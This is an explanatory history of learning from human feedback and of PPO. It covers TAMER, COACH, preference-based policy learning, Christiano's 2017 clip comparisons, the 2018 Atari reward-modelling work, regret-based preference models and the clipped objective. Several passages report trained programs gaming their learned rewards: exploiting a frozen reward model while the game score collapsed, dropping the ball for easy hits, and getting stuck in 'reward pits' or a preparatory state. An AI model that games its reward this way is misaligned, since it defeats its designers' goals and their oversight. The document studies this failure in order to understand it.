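Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared an average of 66 lines, while one earlier learning method had needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they took thousands of games and had learned nothing after 500. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve TAMER's play further. Nineteen people also trained it on mountain car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. For the first five episodes, TAMER did better than a conventional algorithm tuned for 20 episodes, and afterwards it did about as well. In each task, at least a quarter of the trainers could not program a computer.

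### Feedback on the current policy

TAMER's model works best if an action in a given state always earns the same feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people instead reward an action when it improves on the learner's earlier behaviour and punish the same action when it does not. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight across the green, took an unnecessarily long detour, or took the best route. In the third round, it always took the detour. Workers rated its first step in that round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been crossing the green, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

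The advantage function follows the same pattern, since a good action's advantage falls to zero once the program always takes it. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore replaced the return minus the baseline in REINFORCE with the trainer's feedback, and called the algorithm COACH. The feedback replaces the critic, so the program needs no value function, and the policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback. COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average, but this condition is hard to meet because the trainer has to guess the policy by watching the program act.

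The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of the five and failed on the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. TAMER also tended to forget what it had learned. After many quick presses had taught the robot to stay put near the ball, one more press lowered TAMER's estimate of the reward for staying, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive press makes the action more likely. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors and used the training strategies that COACH was designed for, so the comparison probably favours COACH.

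### Inverse reinforcement learning

A person can also show a program what to do instead of judging it. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the program works out a reward function from demonstrations. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a common version. The designer lists some features of each state, such as the speed of a car or whether it has hit a pedestrian, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program finds the best policy for its current weights, adjusts the weights until the expert's demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far by some margin, and repeats. The margin rules out a reward that is the same everywhere, which would make every policy optimal.

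Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated demonstrations as evidence about the demonstrator's preferences and computed how probable different preferences were. Learning from demonstrations is therefore closely related to learning from judgements, but it requires a person who can do the task. Knox and Stone gave two examples where this is a problem: piloting a simulated helicopter, which takes an expert, and controlling systems with too many moving parts for any simple set of controls. Someone who cannot fly the helicopter may still be able to tell which of two flights went better.

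### Preferences between trajectories

Akrour's group in Paris came to preferences through swarms of small robots. People know what they want the swarm to do, but they can hardly write down a reward for an individual robot or show it how to move. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, therefore had the robot do the demonstrating:

1. The robot runs a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands.
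2. An expert ranks the result against earlier ones.
3. The program fits a score to the rankings.
4. It searches for a new policy that scores well and behaves differently from the earlier ones, and the robot runs that.

The score is a weighted sum, w·u, where u records the fraction of time the robot spent in each of several hundred kinds of situation. The program finds these kinds by grouping similar sensor and motor readings, then chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, each preferred run scores at least 1 higher than the run it was compared with. The researchers also tried basing the score on the network's parameters instead of the robot's behaviour, but the program learned very little, because a tiny change in the parameters can completely change what the robot does.

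APRIL, from the same group, improved the choice of which run to show the expert next. Many weightings are usually consistent with the rankings so far. Under each weighting, the program takes the score of the new run or of the best earlier run, whichever is higher. It then averages these scores over the weightings and shows the new run with the highest average. Suppose two weightings are equally plausible and the best run so far scores 0.6 under both. A new run that scores 0.7 under both has an average of 0.7. A riskier run that scores 1 under one weighting and 0 under the other has an average of (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, because the expert can reject it and keep the old run. The program therefore shows the riskier run, and the expert's answer also settles which weighting is right.

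In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had the expert compare pairs of short clips instead of whole runs. The clips in a pair start from the same state and are typically 10 time steps long. The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what that policy would do, with errors that follow Thurstone's bell curve. The program uses the answers to infer which target policies are plausible, and adopts the most probable one it finds. It does this without learning a reward or using reinforcement learning.

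Wilson and colleagues also tested two ways to choose the questions. One draws two plausible policies and looks for a starting state from which they behave differently. The other, about ten times slower, estimates how much the answer to each candidate question would change the probabilities the program assigns to different policies. Random questions often produced two clips that looked nearly the same, so the answers provided little information. On two of the four tasks, though, random questions did almost as well as chosen ones.

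Daniel and colleagues (2014) trained a robot to grasp objects using a person's numerical ratings. Their program chose which of the robot's attempts to ask the person to rate and estimated the reward for the rest.

In *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the program also allows for the user's mistakes. It assumes that the user always picks the better of two runs if their scores differ by more than a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct choice falls steadily to 50% as the difference shrinks to zero. With δ = 2, a difference of 1 gives a 75% chance. In tests with a simulated user, the program learned more slowly when it assumed a less reliable user. It went on showing poor runs that were hard to tell apart, so the user made more mistakes.

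The table gives the size of some of these experiments. In every row, a program played the part of the expert.

| Work | Task | Policy parameters | Judgements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Robot in a simulated maze | 121 | 39 | Reached the goal (140 judgements without a learned score) |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | 37 | 15 | Matched inverse reinforcement learning |
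| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Drug doses for a simulated cancer patient | 397 | 15 | Matched inverse reinforcement learning |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain car | 16 | 50 | Matched more than 500 random questions |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Balancing a bicycle | 210 | 15 | Kept the bicycle upright |

Inverse reinforcement learning reached the best policy after two rounds on the cancer task and seven on mountain car, but it started from an expert demonstration. The preference method found the best policy with 15 binary answers.

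A separate line of work compared single actions. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng and colleagues (2011) tried the available actions in a state, followed the current policy after each, and trained a model to rank the actions by their outcomes. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) developed this further, with an interest in problems such as medical treatment, where a designer would otherwise have to decide how many points to deduct for a patient's death. But Wilson and colleagues pointed out that the rankings in the 2011 version came from a known reward function, not from questions to an expert.

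### Why these methods stayed small

Most of the evidence that preferences could train a policy came from simulated experts. For the maze robot, for instance, a rule picked whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Such judgements have none of the inconsistency that comes from people getting bored or changing their minds. People did train TAMER, COACH and the artificial arm, but they gave feedback by pressing keys instead of making comparisons.

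The scores were also too simple for harder tasks. A weighted sum works only if the features already capture what matters, and researchers usually chose the features by hand. MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, based theirs on the colours of the ball and a cylinder. Akrour and colleagues avoided this by grouping sensor readings automatically, but the number of groups grows exponentially as the grouping becomes finer. Their maze robot had only eight sensors and two motors, whereas an Atari screen has more than 30,000 pixels. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network in 2017.

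When an expert compares whole runs, the answer does not show which part of a run was good or bad, and a mountain car run could last 1,000 time steps. Akrour and colleagues recognised in 2011 that an expert may be reacting to only a fragment of a run. Comparing short clips solves this problem, but Wilson and colleagues needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state, and a sensible range of states to start from.

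COACH and the artificial arm were also limited because they could learn only while someone was giving feedback. That was acceptable for a behaviour that takes two minutes to teach. But Christiano and colleagues put the experience needed to play Atari games well at thousands of hours, and a trainer working 40 hours a week would take about six months to watch the first thousand.

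## Games and simulated robots trained from human comparisons, 2017 to 2018

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues described a way to train a deep reinforcement learning program on human judgements. People compared a small sample of short clips from its play, so no one had to watch it for months. A full Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play. The 5,500 comparisons for that run covered at most 11,000 clips of 1.7 seconds each, or about five hours, which is just over 0.5% of the total.

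### Acting, comparing and fitting

The method consists of three processes that run at the same time, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of predicted rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this play, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. The network that predicts rewards, now usually called a reward model, trains on the comparisons collected so far.

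Clips last one to two seconds. The person can also declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". The two clips usually start from different situations, so the method, unlike that of Wilson and colleagues, does not need a simulator that can jump to a chosen state.

The reward model predicts a reward for every time step, but people judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the predicted rewards in each clip and used the totals as the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

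Suppose the model gives the preferred clip a 73% chance of being chosen. Training then raises the predicted reward of every step in that clip in proportion to the 0.27 shortfall, and lowers that of every step in the other clip by the same amount. A single comparison therefore does not show which moment mattered. But over many comparisons, a resting paddle appears about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so its increases and decreases cancel out, while a breaking brick appears mostly in preferred clips, so its predicted reward rises.

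The formula needs a correction because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which changes a predicted chance of P to 0.9P + 0.05 and caps it at 95%. If the totals differ by 10 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual choice) is about 3 with the correction and about 10 without it, so one mistake distorts the model much less.

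Because a few thousand comparisons are not many for training a neural network, the researchers held back about a third of them to check for overfitting. They trained an ensemble, normally of three networks, each on its own random resample of the data, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the reward. To choose which clips people would compare, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the networks disagreed most. If the three networks estimate the chance that a person will prefer the left clip at 10%, 50% and 90%, the person's answer will correct at least one of them, whereas if all three estimates are 50%, the clips may simply be equally good.

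Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with TRPO on the simulated robots and A2C on the Atari games. PPO did not come out until a month later. They preferred policy gradient methods because the reward changes as the reward model learns, and these methods had already coped with changing rewards in imitation learning. On-policy methods also discard their data after each update, so they don't keep learning from rewards that the model has since revised. The team used standard settings for both algorithms, except that they adjusted TRPO's bonus for randomness. TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, which may not be enough when the reward changes.

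The researchers also had to remove clues about the task. In a walking task, the episode usually ends when the robot falls over, which gives the program information about the goal even if it receives no reward. The researchers replaced such endings with a penalty that the program had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the program and covered the score with a black box.

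### Results on robots and Atari games

Contractors did most of the labelling. They got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison, so a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. The researchers also ran the method with simulated labellers that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they trained ordinary reinforcement learning programs directly on the true reward.

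With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks, though training was less stable. On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones. On the four-legged "ant", human labels worked clearly better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. With 1,400 simulated labels, the method did slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model had learned to give credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which makes learning easier.

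Each result from human labels comes from a single run, while the other robot results are averages of five runs and the other Atari results averages of three. An author rather than a contractor labelled two of the eight robot tasks, the cheetah and a reaching arm. Small differences between human and simulated labels on any one task could therefore be luck, but the comparison with the true reward is convincing for the method as a whole.

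The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated labels, the program matched or came close to true-reward training on Beam Rider and Pong. It eventually came near that level on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training with 5,500 human labels worked about as well as training with the same number of simulated labels, or slightly worse, and often about as well as training with 40% fewer simulated labels. The contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked uneven hours, so some stretches of training got many labels and others few.

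In Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours, the program trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, a program that moves at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so A2C learned little even from the true score. The human labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the program trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score.

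The researchers then taught behaviours for which nobody had a reward function, and gave the feedback themselves. A simulated one-legged hopper learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The cheetah learned to run on one leg after 800. In Enduro, a program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with the other cars, although changes in the background disrupted its driving.

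A day of training on a rented machine with 16 processors and one GPU cost about $25, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. Christiano and colleagues concluded that using even fewer labels would save little, since labelling now cost roughly as much as computing.

### Which parts mattered

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with one part removed at a time, using simulated labels. Performance fell most when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model was then trained only on situations that an early policy reached, and a later policy could score well on it while playing badly. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

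The researchers tested clips against single frames only on the robot tasks, where single frames would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand any clip, and beyond that their time grew with its length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this initial time was no longer most of the total.

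On the robot tasks, training the reward model on comparisons worked much better than training it on scores. A model trained to predict each clip's total reward had trouble because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers reduced every reward to its sign, neither method was consistently better. The scores came from the simulator, so the test didn't address the researchers' main reason for using comparisons, which was that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

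Choosing pairs by disagreement was the least successful part of the method. On some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random, and the next team to use the method dropped this step.

### Demonstrations and exploited reward models

In the hardest Atari games, a program that starts by moving at random may never do anything worth preferring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed this by first training the program to imitate recorded games of an expert player. The program then trained on a reward model as in 2017, with up to 6,800 comparisons. In some runs the system also generated its own labels by ranking any clip from the expert above a clip from the program's early play.

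The method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and scored higher than the human expert in Pong and Enduro. Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before scoring any points. Even a fifth of the recordings of the expert's play, typically a single playthrough, improved results considerably. In Enduro, the recordings made results worse because the expert was not very good at the game.

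Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with a form of deep Q-learning, which reuses stored play. They rescored this play with the current reward model each time the program learned from it, so that the rewards would not be outdated. The table compares the two algorithms when trained with simulated labels and no demonstrations.

| Game | A2C, 5,500 labels (2017) | Deep Q-learning, 6,800 labels (2018) |
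|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Learning from comparisons evidently does not depend on policy gradients, and a poor score may be due more to the reinforcement learning algorithm than to the reward model.

The team also took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new program on it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training with a reward model that was still being updated, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new program learned behaviour that the frozen model wrongly scored highly, so the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, a problem known as reward over-optimisation. When labelling continued during training, the researchers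 saw only temporary drops, because people could mark down the new behaviour once it became common. They found no lasting exploitation under those conditions, but only in Atari games, where a bad outcome is easy to see.

Programs trained on human labels did worse than those trained on simulated labels in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beam Rider. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, but simulated labels with that error rate seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge. More often, people had taught the program a different goal from the game's. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the score ignores, and the program became passive. They also favoured clips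 in which the program seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led to what Ibarz and colleagues called "reward pits", where the program repeated the promising-looking move without making progress.

### Reward modelling as a research programme

Also in November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed extending the approach far beyond games. To build systems that act as their users intend, they proposed training a reward model on user feedback to learn the goal, and using reinforcement learning to train a policy to achieve it. Keeping the goal in a separate network lets researchers check whether a failure comes from a wrong goal or a poor policy, and switch to a better learning algorithm without collecting the feedback again.

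The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

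For outcomes too complicated for anyone to judge unaided, they proposed *recursive* reward modelling, in which programs trained on easier tasks help the user evaluate programs on harder ones. Someone judging the design of a bridge might, for instance, use one program to check the load calculations and another to estimate the cost. Each new program can then help evaluate the next.

They acknowledged that the programme might fail, and they left out the question of whose preferences a system should follow. They hoped to spare the user the *credit assignment* problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. The user would judge results, and reinforcement learning would find the actions that lead to them. The reward pits in Atari suggest that people do not keep to this division, since the people giving feedback were rewarding actions for what they might lead to.

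### Do people add up rewards?

The 2017 formula makes the same division. It assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward and ignore where it leads. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues challenged this assumption with simple examples in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). In one, a vehicle loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away. Both total −2, so the formula predicts that people will be evenly split between them.

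Knox's team, which included both creators of TAMER, proposed that people instead judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, regret is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{start}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{end})\Big]$$

where V\* is the value of a state under the best possible policy. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With regret in place of summed reward, the formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

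To test this, they taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each step lowers the van's score, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Fifty people gave 1,812 usable judgements. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, and the summed-reward model 54%. The gap is small, but more direct evidence came from pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, where people's choices still depended on how good the starting and final positions were.

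The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were between 18 and 90 judgements, but both models always did with about 180 or more. However, Knox and colleagues had collected some of these judgements specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without them it led to worse driving than a random policy. The delivery game also suits the regret model because a computer can work out the best route from every square, and nobody can do the equivalent for Breakout.

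They also proved that summed rewards can leave the goal undetermined even with unlimited data. If the reward for every step goes up by 2, the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the predicted choices do too. But the vehicle now earns a point for each step instead of losing one, so its best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because they had removed variable-length episodes. When every run is equally long, adding a constant to the reward does not change which policy is best.

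The 2017 instructions may also have brought people's choices closer to the formula. They told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the program had got there. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tested how much such wording matters, again with the delivery game. People asked simply which path they preferred leaned towards regret. Those asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" leaned slightly more towards summed reward, but each group had only nine people. Teaching people to calculate the summed reward had a larger effect. But when the trained people moved on to a new game, summed reward predicted their choices less well than regret predicted those of an untrained group.

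Ibarz and colleagues gave their labellers the same kind of instruction as in 2017, and those labellers rewarded promising moves anyway. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) offers some evidence from another robotics project, in which five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some kinds of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. Instructions can reduce the mismatch, but there is little reason to think they remove it.

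Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for why the method worked even if the assumption is wrong. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, they argued that a reward model trained on regret-based choices learns the advantage of each action under the best policy. Using this advantage as a reward does no harm if the model is exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so a program earns the most it can, which is 0, by always taking the best action. It can do this without planning ahead. An inexact model is riskier, because a small positive error somewhere on a loop lets the program keep collecting reward by repeating the loop.

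In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) drew a more worrying conclusion from the assumption that people add the value of a clip's final state to the rewards they see. A reward model that scores only states then partly learns each state's value instead of its reward, so it rewards the program for being in a promising position.

Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, a preparatory state worth −1, and a goal worth, for example, 20. After reaching the goal, the program returns to the waiting state and spends about 100 steps there before it can try again. The best it can do is repeat this cycle, for an average reward of about 0.19 per step. But if the reward model gives the preparatory state +1, because people like to see the program about to reach the goal, staying there forever has a predicted reward of 1 per step, compared with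 about 0.21 for the full cycle. The program therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

The two results differ because an advantage subtracts the value of the starting state. A program that stays in a good position has made no progress, so it gets no reward for being there. Marklund's reward model rewards the position again at every step. The Atari reward models of 2017 and 2018 took the last four frames as input but not the action, which makes them more like Marklund's model, and the reward pits look like the same failure. But the proof requires a goal that the program can reach only rarely and a promising state where it can stay indefinitely. Most of the robot tasks of 2017 rewarded steady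 movement or balance and had no such trap.

The regret model also has a weakness, because people may not know the best policy. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raised this objection in *SP3O* and proposed that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus what they expect the program to earn if it carries on in the same way. This requires an impression of the program they are watching, but no knowledge of perfect play. It also fits the finding of MacGlashan and colleagues that trainers' feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Assmus, Zhang and Ying's algorithm doesn't use a reward model. Several people compare each pair of clips, and the algorithm converts the share of votes into an estimated difference in return, which it uses to update the policy directly with the clipping from PPO.

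Most work on language models avoids much of this dispute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues pointed out that people in this work usually compare two complete answers to the same prompt, and that training treats each answer as a single decision. Because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, summed reward and regret rank them the same way. The rankings can differ again when a conversation or task runs over many turns and people judge only part of it.

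## Proximal policy optimisation, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI released proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in July 2017, a month after the first experiments with human comparisons. The algorithm suited both simulated robots and Atari games. It replaces TRPO's trust region with a much simpler mechanism and estimates advantages with a method that the five researchers behind TRPO had published in 2015.

### Generalised advantage estimation

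A3C estimates the advantage of an action by adding up the rewards for a chosen number of steps, k, and using the critic to estimate the rest. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) instead averaged the estimates for every possible k.

They started from the critic's one-step error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

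This is the reward after an action plus the critic's new estimate, minus its old estimate. If the critic is exact, the average δ after an action equals that action's advantage. Adding up k of these errors, with the usual discounts, gives the k-step estimate from A3C, because every V in the middle cancels. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of the one-step estimate, the two-step estimate and so on, where each weight is λ times the one before. With λ = 0.95, the first three weights are 5%, 4.75% and 4.5%. The whole average simplifies to

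$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

A program can calculate these estimates backwards from the end of a trajectory, since each estimate is δ plus γλ times the estimate for the next step. Kimura and Kobayashi had proposed the formula in 1998 and Wawrzyński in 2009. The 2015 paper added a more general analysis and combined the formula with TRPO.

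Suppose a round of the small Breakout game lasts three ticks and ends with a broken brick, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The critic gives the three positions values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Without a discount (γ = 1), the one-step errors are 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, then 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, then 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. With λ = 0.95, the estimated advantage of the first action is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.9025 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

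| Estimated advantage | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | −0.1 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Second action | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Third action | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With λ = 0, training makes the first action less likely even though a brick broke, because the critic's estimate fell after it. This may be a mistake. Suppose the second position leads to a broken brick 70% of the time, so the critic's 0.5 is too low and the first action's true advantage is +0.1. The λ = 0 estimate is still −0.1 on every play, and this *bias* will remain however much data is collected unless the critic improves. With λ = 1, the estimate is the return minus 0.6, which is 0.4 on 70% of plays and −0.6 on the others. It averages the correct 0.1 but has high *variance*, with a single estimate typically off by 0.46. With λ = 0.95, only a twentieth of the critic's error remains, so the average is 0.09 if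 the critic is right about the third position.

In such a short game, the estimate is nearly as noisy with λ = 0.95 as with λ = 1. The lower value reduces noise more in long games. With γ = 0.99, the critic's error 100 ticks after an action has a weight of 37% in the estimate when λ = 1 and 0.2% when λ = 0.95.

Schulman and colleagues considered bias the more serious problem, since extra data reduces variance but a biased gradient can lead to a poor policy however much data is used. The discount γ also reduces noise by ignoring distant rewards, but it distorts the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas lowering λ distorts it only when the critic is wrong. With a perfect critic, the first δ contains the action's whole effect on average, and the later ones add only noise. The researchers suggested that this difference in bias explains why the best λ in their experiments was well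 below the best γ.

They tested the method with TRPO on three-dimensional robots in MuJoCo. A two-legged robot with ten motors learned a fast, stable run in 1,000 updates, which took 5.8 days of simulated time. Over nine runs per setting, λ between 0.96 and 0.99 worked best. On a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 worked better than λ = 0. When the task was getting up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well. The one-step estimate performed poorly overall.

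The program has to calculate the advantages before it trains the critic on the same batch. If it trained the critic first and the critic fitted the batch perfectly, every δ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

### Why replace TRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted an algorithm as reliable and data-efficient as TRPO that used only ordinary gradients. A TRPO update uses *second-order* information, the curvature of the KL divergence, which requires adding conjugate gradient steps and a line search to the usual training code. Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, had already objected that the repeated products with the Fisher matrix could require a prohibitive amount of computation on large problems.

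TRPO was also incompatible with networks that use *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. The same parameters then give slightly different action probabilities each time, so a tight limit on the KL divergence is hard to enforce. TRPO was also incompatible with networks in which the policy and the critic share layers, as they do in A3C. Training the critic then changes the policy as well, but TRPO's step calculation covers only the policy's objective. When OpenAI released PPO, it pointed out that such sharing was common in Atari and other tasks where the program learns from images.

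The simplest first-order method, used in A2C, takes one gradient step on each batch and then discards it. Taking several steps would get more use out of each batch, but after the first step the data no longer come from the current policy. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient often made destructively large changes to the policy.

### The clipped objective

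The starting point is TRPO's surrogate, in which the probability ratio multiplies each estimated advantage. The PPO paper writes the ratio as r_t(θ), which has nothing to do with the reward r_t:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right]$$

This objective is dangerous without a limit on how far the policy can move. If an action with a probability of 1% gets a positive advantage estimate, the objective keeps increasing until that probability reaches 100%, a ratio of 100, even though the estimate is a single noisy number.

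A first attempt at a remedy is to replace the ratio with a clipped version that stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.1 or 0.2. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 1.3 counts as 1.2 and a ratio of 0.7 counts as 0.8. Beyond the band the objective is flat, so there is nothing to gain from moving further. But clipping alone would also make it flat when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. PPO therefore takes whichever is lower, the clipped or the unclipped value:

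$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With ε = 0.2, the four possible cases outside the band are these:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Zero |
| +2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Raises the probability |
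| −2 | 1.3 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | Zero |

The gradient is zero once a good action has become more than 20% more likely or a bad action more than 20% less likely. In the two middle rows, a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely. This can happen because all the samples share one set of parameters, so a step that improves the objective on the rest of the batch may move a particular action's probability in the wrong direction. The minimum then selects the unclipped value, whose gradient is not zero, so later steps can correct the error.

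OpenAI's introductory page *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains the formula more simply. Each sample contributes the ratio times the advantage, up to a ceiling. The ceiling is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 for an advantage of +2, and 0.8 × −2 = −1.6 for an advantage of −2.

At the start of an update the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1, which is inside the band, and the first gradient step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Clipping can only affect later steps on the same data, which are the steps that had previously destroyed policies.

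Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy far from the old one, but according to the same OpenAI page, the policy can still end up too far away. Once the ratio for a good action passes 1.2, that sample contributes no gradient, but gradients from other samples can push the ratio higher. The code accompanying that page measures the average KL divergence during the update and stops once it passes a threshold, usually around 0.01 to 0.05 nats.

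A fixed band for the ratio also allows very different amounts of KL divergence, depending on the action's original probability. In the Breakout game, a ratio of 1.2 raises the probability of going left from 50% to 60%, a divergence of 0.02 nats, which is twice the limit in the 2015 TRPO experiments. The same ratio raises a probability of 1% to 1.2%, a divergence of about 0.0002 nats.

Schulman and colleagues described the clipped objective as a pessimistic estimate, or lower bound, of the unclipped surrogate. But the surrogate can exceed the true return, as it did in the game where one jump helped and two did harm. The guarantee from the TRPO bound, which was already weak at practical step sizes, does not carry over to PPO, so the evidence for clipping has to come from experiments.

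### The adaptive KL penalty

The PPO paper also describes a second version that keeps the KL divergence in the objective:

$$L^{KLPEN}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t - \beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_{old}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)\big)\right]$$

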